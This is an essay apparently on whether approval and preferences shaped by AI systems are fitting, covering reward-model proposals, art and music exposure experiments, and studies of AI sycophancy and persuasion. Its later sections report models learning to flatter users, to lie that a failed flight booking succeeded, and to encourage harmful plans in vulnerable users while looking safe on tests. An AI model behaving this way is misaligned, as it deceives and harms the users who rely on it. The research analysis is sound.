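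Natural shifts reward avoids this by using the preferences people would have had without the AI. It leaves ordinary Bob alone and still lets him change his mind. But "natural" here means only that the AI didn't cause the change. If Bob's brother was going to convert him next month anyway, the system would start serving converted Bob then. If Elsa was about to join the cult, it would treat the love of jazz the cult gave her as part of her natural development. So this isn't a test of authenticity, let alone of fittingness.

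ParetoUD is the strictest of the eight. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every evaluator the person could become must rate the policy at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

EUθ(policy) ≥ EUθ(doing nothing), for every θ

Here EUθ is the expected total reward as evaluator θ scores it. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing policy scores higher with one evaluator without scoring lower with another. Ordinary Bob loses 110 points every time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, so he vetoes it. Tired Diana vetoes the AI's nudge for the same reason, so she stays on the couch.

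Even this test can let bad influence through. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Carroll and colleagues list this as optimal under ParetoUD, though they find it hard to say whether it is acceptable. Every possible Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. Each also has a fixed level of worry about water, whatever the AI does, so the comparison doesn't count the added anxiety. No version of Charlie objects, even though his new fear might well be too strong to be fitting.

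Only privileged reward lets a designer take fittingness into account. A designer who knew which evaluator's attitudes fit their objects could choose that evaluator, as Hume chose his true judges. The evaluator might be someone nobody could become. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed going by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But the designer has to know what has merit, because the model doesn't contain that information. Derek's case also shows that an AI that serves the right evaluator may still turn the person into a different evaluator.

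### Preferences about one's own preferences

Another approach is to ask people how they want to change. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two relevant kinds of preference. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, as when someone wishes they didn't have a racist instinct. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form, as when someone is happy to learn to like opera from a friend but not from subliminal messages.

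Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no causal analysis of a recommender's influence can replace knowledge of users' preferences about their own preferences. Some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes. A system that avoided changing this preference would not help that author. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item will change a user and ask for consent first, a bit like film classifiers' warnings about a film's content.

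This would help with Bob and Diana. If Bob never wants to become a conspiracy theorist and Diana would like to start enjoying exercise, the AI has a reason to treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such preferences directly, because its reward functions don't score changes from one cognitive state to another.

Adding those scores wouldn't be enough, however. Suppose ordinary Bob gives −1,000 to being converted, on top of his other scores, and we still score each step by his current preferences. Converting him now earns 100H − 1,200 in total, against 10H for leaving him alone. The AI would therefore leave him alone if there were 13 steps or fewer, but convert him if there were 14 or more. To protect him reliably, the AI would have to treat his objection as a veto.

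Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around even a veto by first changing what Bob wants to want, and then changing his other preferences with his full consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but don't know how hard it would be to shift them.

These proposals test whether a preference is authentic. Meta-preferences resemble Frankfurt's higher-order desires, and Franklin and colleagues use Colburn's account of autonomy to explain why hidden influence is objectionable. But an attitude can satisfy a meta-preference or be formed autonomously without being fitting, since someone can choose to take a pill that makes them value a cup of mud.

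*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sets a similar standard. It associates flourishing with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision, and denies that satisfying a preference an AI has induced amounts to flourishing. Being informed makes fitting attitudes more likely, but the refrigerator connoisseurs could meet all three conditions without their approval being fitting.

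### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is hopeless to try to stop AI systems from changing people's preferences, and propose limits on how they may do so. Their model treats a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and divides the preferences into layers that run from momentary wants through goals and identity to values. It also separates the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app presents its options. The AI tries to increase the person's well-being over time, but only by policies that meet five conditions:

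1. Inner coherence: the layers of preference don't conflict too much over time.
2. Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person doesn't regret how things went.
3. Bounded influence: the person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
4. Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences aren't expected to grow.
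5. Empowerment: the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

The first condition tests neither fittingness nor authenticity, since the neuroscientists who changed Jason gave him values that fit together very well. Converted Bob would easily pass the second, even though it looks like a test of authenticity, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement from the person's final preferences. The second condition therefore has the same weakness as final reward, and the other conditions have to make up for it.

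Bounded influence limits the amount of change, whether or not the change is for the better, so it could forbid making Victor an admirer of kindness overnight. What it permits depends heavily on the baseline, which might be minimal intervention in one setting and a good human tutor in another. Kanwal and Tran accept that how people would develop if left alone is a poor baseline in cases like addiction, where not intervening does harm. The fifth condition is close to Feinberg's idea of an open future, and like openness in education, it mainly affects whether people can correct their attitudes later.

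Epistemic integrity best distinguishes the four stories. It forbids the AI from persuading Bob of false theories but allows it to show him genuine test results about his water. It also allows an honest nudge to Diana but forbids the forged letter. This improves on the original model, which couldn't separate any of these cases. But the condition rules out the forged letter even though Diana's enthusiasm for exercise may be fitting. It tests whether the AI has misled someone about the facts, which has more to do with whether their attitudes are well based than with whether they are fitting.

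Kanwal and Tran also restrict it to factual errors and exclude moral disagreement. This is sensible, since few people would want an AI system correcting their values, but it means that someone could pass all five conditions with an unfitting love. For example, an AI might gradually get a man to love the hum of refrigerators while staying within the limits on influence. It tells him nothing false, his preferences don't conflict, he can still give up the hobby, and at the end he is delighted with how things went.

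Kanwal and Tran could answer that the AI is supposed to increase his true well-being, which on their view has objective as well as subjective dimensions. If loving a worthless hum adds nothing to his life, the AI has no reason to encourage it. But they say that nobody can observe true well-being directly, so the AI has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and what people say. Once he loves the hum, he spends his evenings beside the refrigerator and gives the AI top ratings, which would suggest to the AI that the hum is good for him.

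## Experiments and surveys on produced liking

In a thought experiment, we can suppose that the hum of refrigerators is worthless. Psychologists who get real people to like things can't do this, so they need a way to measure how good those things are. Some experiments include such a measure, and their results give some idea of whether an outside influence makes people like good and bad things equally.

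### Familiar paintings

People tend to like something more after seeing it repeatedly, even if they don't remember seeing it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and James Cutting suspected that it helps famous paintings stay famous. Cutting (2003) took 66 works from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who bought his Impressionist friends' pictures, and matched each with a similar work by the same artist. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of all 132 works and found 4,232 in 980 books.

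Cutting used these counts to estimate how often people had probably seen each picture. When 166 Cornell undergraduates picked their favourite from each pair, they chose the more often published picture 59 per cent of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. A group of 19 academics and graduate students chose the more published picture 57 per cent of the time, but 63 children aged six to nine did so only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

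These results don't rule out quality as the explanation. Publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often, and adults may notice merits that children miss. Hume thought that good critics need practice, so he would have expected something like this.

Cutting therefore tried to change people's preferences himself. At the start of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed about a dozen paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term he showed the less published picture in each pair four times and the more published one only once. At the end, 116 students chose the more published picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the same 51 pairs in the first study.

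Quality can't easily explain this difference, since showing a painting four times doesn't improve it. The comparison isn't perfect, because Cutting used a class from two years earlier instead of assigning people to groups at random. But the preference for the more published picture was weaker in 41 of the pairs, so a few odd paintings can't account for the result.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether exposure can make people prefer bad paintings to good ones. Both pictures in a pair were by the same Impressionist, and Cutting assumed that many works outside the canon are as good as those in it. If the two pictures were about equally good, the students who switched between them needn't have made a mistake. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to a critic, Cutting says that he has never denied that quality matters. He left it out because he had no idea how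 to assess it.

### Kinkade and Millais

"Mere Exposure to Bad Art" reports a similar experiment by four philosophers, using paintings they considered bad. They used works by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics" (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013, *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*). More than a hundred students saw some of the pictures once and others four or five times (University of Leeds, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*).

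The students liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated exposure, but this didn't happen with Millais's. The university quotes one of the researchers as saying that students came to like Millais's paintings more, whereas the researchers' joint article says only that liking for them didn't fall as it did for Kinkade's.

If this result holds for art in general, liking produced by exposure is sensitive to quality. Seeing a picture again would give people another chance to notice its faults, much as Daniel's weeks of listening gave him a chance to notice what was good in jazz. If people still liked a picture after many viewings, their liking would then be some evidence that the picture is good.

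However, Cutting points out that one painter can't represent all bad art. He would want at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period, with each pair giving similar results. Kinkade's subject matter might also explain the result, since he is known for cottages with glowing windows, and students might tire of seeing one after another even if each was well painted.

The measure of quality is also doubtful because it rests on the painters' reputations, and critics' opinions have causes too. Meskin and colleagues suggest testing whether art is bad by looking at it repeatedly and seeing whether we like it less. They report doing this when choosing pictures for a follow-up experiment. They had considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad art, but dropped them after coming to like them more.

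That decision was understandable, but it assumes what the experiment was supposed to test. If researchers remove every supposedly bad painter whose work improves with familiarity, the results for the remaining painters will tend to confirm that familiarity makes bad art seem worse. It would be better to fix the list of bad painters in advance, perhaps by asking critics, and keep Eloyan on it even if everyone in the office had started to like him.

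### Liking by association

Exposure at least involves looking at the thing itself, whereas in evaluative conditioning people come to like or dislike something because it appeared alongside something else they like or dislike. For example, an experimenter might show an unfamiliar symbol next to photographs of puppies and later ask how pleasant the symbol is.

In 2010, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues pooled 214 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis, *Evaluative conditioning in humans*. The average effect was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. It was larger when people knew which things had been paired, and when researchers asked people directly what they liked rather than measuring it indirectly.

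If the experimenter decides at random which symbols appear with puppies, the extra liking is no evidence of which symbols are better. The procedure resembles Elsa's cult in this respect, at least if the founder chose jazz at random. But researchers usually choose symbols that people feel neutral about, so the symbols' own merit has little effect on how much people like them. A half-point rise in liking for a meaningless squiggle therefore doesn't show that the same method could make anyone love a terrible record.

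The finding about awareness also makes it less clear that conditioning always bypasses people's capacity to assess an object. Someone who notices that a new brand of biscuit always appears with happy families may infer that families enjoy it, which is a judgment about the biscuit even if the inference is poor.

### A market for unknown songs

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds measured both influence and quality in one experiment, which they describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On a website, 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs, while others could also see how many earlier visitors had downloaded each one.

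The researchers randomly divided the second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. The same 48 songs were available everywhere, so if a song became a hit in one world and failed in another, its quality couldn't explain the difference. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who saw no counts, since other visitors couldn't influence their choices.

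*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports how unequally downloads were spread across songs in the two main experiments. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is zero if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to one if a single song gets nearly all of them. In the first experiment, which showed the songs in an unranked grid, the coefficient was 0.25 among visitors who saw no download counts and 0.35 among those who did. In the second, which listed the songs in order of downloads, the corresponding figures were 0.20 and 0.51.

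Success also became harder to predict. In the second experiment, a song's share of the downloads differed between worlds by about 1.3 percentage points on average, which is large given that the average share was about 2 per cent. Between groups of visitors who saw no counts, the difference was about 0.4 points.

Salganik and colleagues found that quality still affected how well songs did. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different and got similar results.

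Those experiments showed visitors the true download counts. In *Leading the herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts instead reversed the songs' popularity, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people in the deceived worlds downloaded fewer songs overall. This suggests that false popularity could lead people to try a dull song but couldn't make them like it as much as a good one.

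### Choosing to listen and choosing to keep

It isn't clear that the download counts changed how much anyone liked the songs. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* presents the original experiment as showing that social influence may distort the quality customers perceive. Krumme and colleagues disagree. They divide each visitor's choice into two steps, whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it, and argue that other people's downloads affected only the first.

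Part of their evidence for this is weak. They show that the songs people were most likely to click on weren't the ones people were most likely to download after listening. But these figures come from visitors who saw no counts, so they can't show how people responded to the counts.

A better argument comes from their simulation of the market. The simulated visitors choose a song by the attractiveness of its title, its position on the screen and its download count. Once they have listened, the chance that they download it is fixed, whatever its popularity. For the second experiment, the simulation gave a Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the real data, and its figure for unpredictability was also close. So the counts could have produced the unequal results just by steering people towards certain songs. This doesn't show that the counts had no effect on how people heard those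 songs, because a different model might have fitted the data too.

If Krumme and colleagues are right, the download counts worked rather like Daniel's friend. They led people to listen, and people then made up their own minds. A hit would have many admirers partly because many people had tried it, but each admirer's liking could still be well founded. We would go wrong only if we compared songs by their number of admirers without considering how many people had listened to each.

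The two-step account also suggests that bad songs can't stay popular by luck alone. When Krumme and colleagues ran their simulation for 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, downloads per hundred listens rose from about 39 to 51 because the simulated listeners tried better songs more often. The simulated worlds still differed in which songs did best, but these differences almost disappeared without social influence.

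Another experiment avoids the need to measure quality. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes how Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments on a website to receive an extra positive vote, a negative vote, or neither. The comments in each group should therefore have been equally good on average. Later readers were more likely to vote for comments that started with a positive vote. Comments that started with a negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough extra positive votes to offset them.

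That experiment shows that a single arbitrary vote can increase expressed approval. But some readers may have voted for a comment because it seemed underrated rather than because they loved it.

None of these studies measures merit directly. In the music market, a song's quality is measured by its popularity among visitors who couldn't see each other's choices. If those visitors had all shared the refrigerator connoisseurs' tastes, a recording of the hum would have counted as the best song. The experiments show how much an influence changes what people choose, but we would also have to judge a song's merit to conclude that somebody's liking for it was unfitting.

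### Fitting feelings and deep feelings

In another group of studies, people judge the feelings of characters in stories. Prinzing and colleagues wanted to explain why people hesitate to call a cheerful person happy if, for example, she is a nurse who secretly poisons her patients. People might think her happiness is unfitting, or that it doesn't reflect her "true self", meaning how she feels deep down.

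They first surveyed about 800 people on 38 emotions to check that both ideas made sense to them. Participants thought most emotions could be fitting, with a few exceptions such as lust and obsession. They also thought some unpleasant emotions, including hatred and sadness, could reflect a person's true self.

In the next study, 600 people read about a man called Mario. In some versions he hated Dax, a political activist who either defended minorities' voting rights or worked to undermine them and had links to White supremacists. People thought that the defender of voting rights merited his hatred much less, but that hating her was more a reflection of who Mario really was.

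The researchers found this pattern for hatred again in a study that used abstract descriptions and in another that asked whether the hatred was "true" hatred. They forgot to preregister the last study, which makes it slightly weaker evidence, but three results in the same direction are reasonably convincing. So people can regard an attitude as someone's own while thinking that its object doesn't merit it at all.

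Prinzing and colleagues suggest that unfitting hatred seems to come from within because nobody is likely to have pressured Mario to hate someone kind. They cite earlier research in which people thought racist behaviour reflected a person's true self more if the person had not been raised to be racist. That finding fits the idea that an attitude's origin affects whether people see it as authentic.

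The results for love are less clear. When Mario loved someone dishonest and humourless, people thought his love was less fitting and reflected his true self less. In two other studies, the researchers said nothing about the merits of the woman he loved and varied only whether his love came from deep inside him or was on the surface. People who read that it was on the surface thought she merited his love less.

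This matters for Elsa because her attitude is love, not hatred. One explanation is that people treat authenticity as part of what makes love fitting. Another is that they took Mario's deeper feelings as evidence about the woman. In the matching story about happiness, a core part of Mario either saw his life as essentially good or didn't, and people could easily have taken this as a clue to what his life was like. The second explanation would not count against the object view, but we can't tell from these studies which is right.

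None of the stories said that anyone had implanted Mario's feelings. A feeling can be superficial without being manipulated, and Elsa's love of jazz might be very deep. To find out how people judge implanted feelings, researchers have to tell participants how the feelings came about.

### Love from a pill

In *Prescription for Love*, Lantian, Boudesseul and Cova (2023) asked what ordinary people think of love restored by drugs. In their stories, Paul or Sophie loves the other less after ten years together and gets treatment that brings the love back.

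Their first study had 186 participants, all students in France or Peru. The students rated the decision to take a pill as less morally justified than the decision to have psychological therapy (2.72 against 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 7). But the study found no clear difference in how authentic they thought the love was.

The second study was larger, with 693 people in the United States. It added a version in which the character simply tries to revive the relationship, for instance by spending more time with their partner. These are the average ratings, again from 1 to 7.

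| | Pill | Therapy | Ordinary effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| How authentic the love is | 3.62 | 4.32 | 5.39 |
| How intense it is | 4.46 | 4.94 | 4.91 |
| How long it will last | 3.81 | 4.31 | 4.85 |
| Whether the decision was morally justified | 4.38 | 4.93 | 5.85 |

People thought love from a pill was less authentic than love from therapy, but the gap between therapy and ordinary effort was larger, so a dislike of chemicals can't be the whole explanation. Lantian and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious of any unusual attempt to engineer one's feelings. More than a quarter of those who read about the therapy said it should be banned.

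The ratings may also reflect a general impression of the story. People who thought the love was authentic also tended to find the story realistic and to say that they would have made the same decision. Participants found the story about ordinary effort far more realistic than the other two, which may have raised its other ratings. The statistical analysis suggested that doubts about authenticity partly explained the moral disapproval, but people who disapproved of the pill for some other reason might have rated the love it produced as less authentic.

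In this version of the story, the pill was supposed to help Paul appreciate Sophie's qualities. If it did, his love might be well founded. But the story also said that the pill was "100% reliable" and intensified feelings of love. This suggests that Paul would have loved Sophie again whatever her qualities were, and people may have found that more worrying than his taking a pill.

*Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy* reports a partial replication that changed this detail. The researchers gave each of 288 people in the United Kingdom one of three stories. The first was the original story about the pill, and in the second the pill was only fairly reliable and worked together with factors such as the user's mindset and motivation. The third was about a married couple with two children who took a drug during two sessions of couples therapy and then had to apply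 what they had learned at home.

People rated the love as more authentic in the second and third stories than in the first, even though they didn't find the second story significantly more realistic than the first. The researchers think the ratings rose because the new pill left some room for Paul's own will. That would fit Mele's idea that authenticity depends on whether an influence bypassed the person's capacities.

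The third story is harder to interpret. It was much longer than the others, and it added the children, the therapy and a history of failed attempts to save the marriage. Any of these could have raised the ratings. The study also had no group that read about therapy without a drug, so it doesn't show whether people would rate love from drug-assisted therapy as highly as love from therapy alone. Two of the researchers, Earp and Savulescu, had proposed this use of drugs, but that is no reason to doubt the numbers.

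Neither team asked whether Sophie merited Paul's love. A better test for our purposes would make Sophie kind and funny in half of the stories and cruel in the other half, and would have Paul's love return through either a pill or ordinary effort. Researchers could then ask separately whether she merits his love and whether the love is authentic.

If people said that kind Sophie merits Paul's love equally in both cases, but that the love from the pill is less authentic, their judgments would agree with the object view. They could still be wrong, since a survey of the refrigerator connoisseurs would also show almost unanimous agreement that the hum deserves to be loved.

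## Approval produced by AI systems

Suppose Daniel misses his sister's birthday dinner to hear a band, and she stops speaking to him. He asks a chatbot whether he was wrong, and it replies that he was being true to himself. Daniel gives the answer a thumbs-up and feels better about having missed the dinner. So the chatbot has raised his approval of both its own answer and his conduct.

Both kinds of approval could be fitting. Perhaps his sister told him to go and then changed her mind. But if he had promised to be at the dinner, his conduct doesn't merit approval, and an answer approving of it is bad advice. We can learn little from his thumbs-up about which of these happened if the chatbot would have reassured him either way. So in each study of AI influence, it matters whether that influence favoured what was true or good.

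### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system agrees with or flatters its users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

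That limits how much Daniel could learn from a model's reassurance. Even if the models approved of everyone who had behaved well, their approval would be only about twice as likely for good conduct as for bad (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.51). If he started with a 50% chance of having been right, reassurance would raise it to about 66%. Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of who was right, but the result also held with judgements from paid online participants.

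Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real dispute from their own past with an AI system for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version to endorse the user's actions and another to disapprove of them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with an endorsing AI than with a critical one.

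| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the second experiment, people who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Some participants described the endorsing AI as "objective" or "fair".

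The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

The critical AI wasn't responding to merit either. There is some reason to think it was right in the imagined disputes, because it agreed with the forum, but in the third experiment its verdict depended on which version of the AI the participant had been given. The 2025 version of the paper explains that the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes, so some people may have become willing to apologise for something they were right to do. A chatbot that criticises everyone is no better a guide to conduct than one that flatters everyone, but people preferred the flattering one and were more willing to use it again, which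 gives companies a reason to build it.

### Persuasion with facts

AI systems can also persuade people of views they didn't hold before. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

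The most effective instruction was to have the model give people facts and evidence. This shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. A month after the first experiment, around 40 per cent of the shift GPT-4o had produced remained.

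Good teachers persuade people with facts too, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. This may be because people can easily notice how much evidence they are getting but can't check most of it during a nine-minute chat.

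Someone persuaded in this way has been given reasons, so the influence doesn't bypass their capacity to assess the policy. It may exploit that capacity by giving them false information. Suppose a woman supports a new railway because a chatbot invented a figure for how many cars the railway would take off the road. If the railway is a good idea anyway, her support is fitting but badly based.

The persuasion also wasn't aimed at the truth, because the researchers decided in advance which position each model would defend on issues from a politically balanced set of 707. People may still have resisted the worse positions more, which would make their agreement slightly informative, but we can't tell whether they did from an average across all the positions.

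Talking to an AI can also correct false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and a model argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. The conversations didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, which suggests that they weakened false beliefs specifically. So an AI can persuade people without misleading them. In both studies the models persuaded people with information, and whether approval produced this way is fitting depends largely on whether the model would have argued just as well for the opposite view.

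### What a model can learn from thumbs-up ratings

A model can learn to flatter or mislead people without being instructed to, if its developer trains it to get good ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Carroll also led the work on dynamic-reward models, in which an AI can raise its score by changing the person who scores it.

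The researchers started with a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, a user asked a chatbot to book a flight, and the booking failed with an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip by asking, for example, whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A user who thinks he has a ticket is reasonable to give a thumbs-up, but his approval is unfitting because the chatbot has lied to him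 and he has no ticket.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or theft. At first, all the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Williams and colleagues then limited this response to some users, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

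A thumbs-up from one of the vulnerable users was evidence *against* the advice, just as a customer's love of a record is evidence against the record when the company mostly hypes bad ones. But a developer could easily miss this, because a developer who read ten conversations at random would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

The experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings but does not measure how often real people give them. The cues were also unusually clear because the researchers had asked another model to write gullibility into the users' descriptions, so real users are presumably harder to tell apart. However, the training method was fairly weak, and the researchers expected more powerful methods to produce more effective manipulation.

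They also tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using other models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

### The GPT-4o update

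A milder case arose in a real product about six months later, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

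OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first post about the problem, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

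Ratings also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. It had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests looked good, but some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The users' approval was weak evidence of quality because the model's fault was itself a cause of approval. Asking more users the same question wouldn't have helped much. There were fewer testers, but they judged the model against a description of how it should behave, which gave them some way to notice when an answer was pleasant but bad.

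This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI says only that each may have contributed. It also points out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. So ratings can be informative about some faults, such as broken code, but misleading about flattery.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users seemed to like the model.

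### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, and at two other institutions have studied how AI influences people in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. On their definition, someone can be disempowered, to a greater or lesser degree, in three ways:

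1. the person has a false picture of the world
2. the person makes inauthentic value judgements, which don't reflect what he or she really values
3. the person acts in ways that don't fit those values

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, which would distort her value judgement. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express her position, which would distort her action.

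A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had a Claude model classify each conversation as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. When beliefs were at risk, Claude had usually agreed with something the user already suspected, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" to a theory about being under surveillance, and had seldom made things up.

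To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were a thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion.

Higher ratings don't show that people preferred being misled. The people who had these conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. People also choose whether to leave a rating. But if users disliked this kind of influence when it happened, we would expect the ratings to be lower.

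### Ratings after people act

Users gave a thumbs-up less often than the baseline in conversations with signs that the harm had actually occurred, where they seemed to have made value judgements or taken actions that weren't really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

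Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases, so the low ratings are unsurprising and don't establish that people see through the AI's influence once they have acted on it. People who sent a message written by Claude and were happy with the result would mostly not have been counted. Regret is also an uncertain guide to merit. If a man sends his brother an apology that Claude drafted and the brother replies with insults, the man may wish he had never sent it, even though he owed the apology.

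Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving above-average ratings, even when they seemed to have acted on those beliefs. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them, and most of them still held the false beliefs. They resemble converted Bob, who rates the AI highly because it converted him. Giving people time to reflect therefore helps only if something shows them their mistake in the meantime.

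Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passive. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. This makes the word "manipulation" less apt, at least if it implies that the AI forced anything on them. But asking for reassurance doesn't make it accurate, just as choosing to take a pill that makes you admire a cup of mud doesn't give the mud any merit. If a user asks whether her neighbours are spying on her and believes the AI when it wrongly says they are, her belief is false whether or not she wanted that answer.

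### Authentic values and good ones

The second and third parts of Sharma and colleagues' definition set a standard of authenticity, not of fittingness. Sharma and colleagues say that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if its intentions are good. In the forest example, they say that an AI pressuring the woman into ranking the environment above economic needs would be equally disempowering, so their verdict does not depend on how much the forest matters.

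By this standard, Victor would count as disempowered if an AI had pressured him into admiring kindness. That may be right about his autonomy, but his admiration would still be fitting. Someone who despises kindness and has an AI help him write a cruel letter would not count as disempowered, provided his beliefs were accurate and the letter expressed his values. (The researchers excluded conversations where users showed malicious intent, because they held that an AI shouldn't empower people to cause harm.) Only the first part of the definition, about accurate beliefs, directly concerns whether an attitude fits its object.

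The study also shows how far the two standards can diverge. Developers often train an AI with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations in which a user invites the AI to take over a judgement or decision, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that a preference model scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering answers were.

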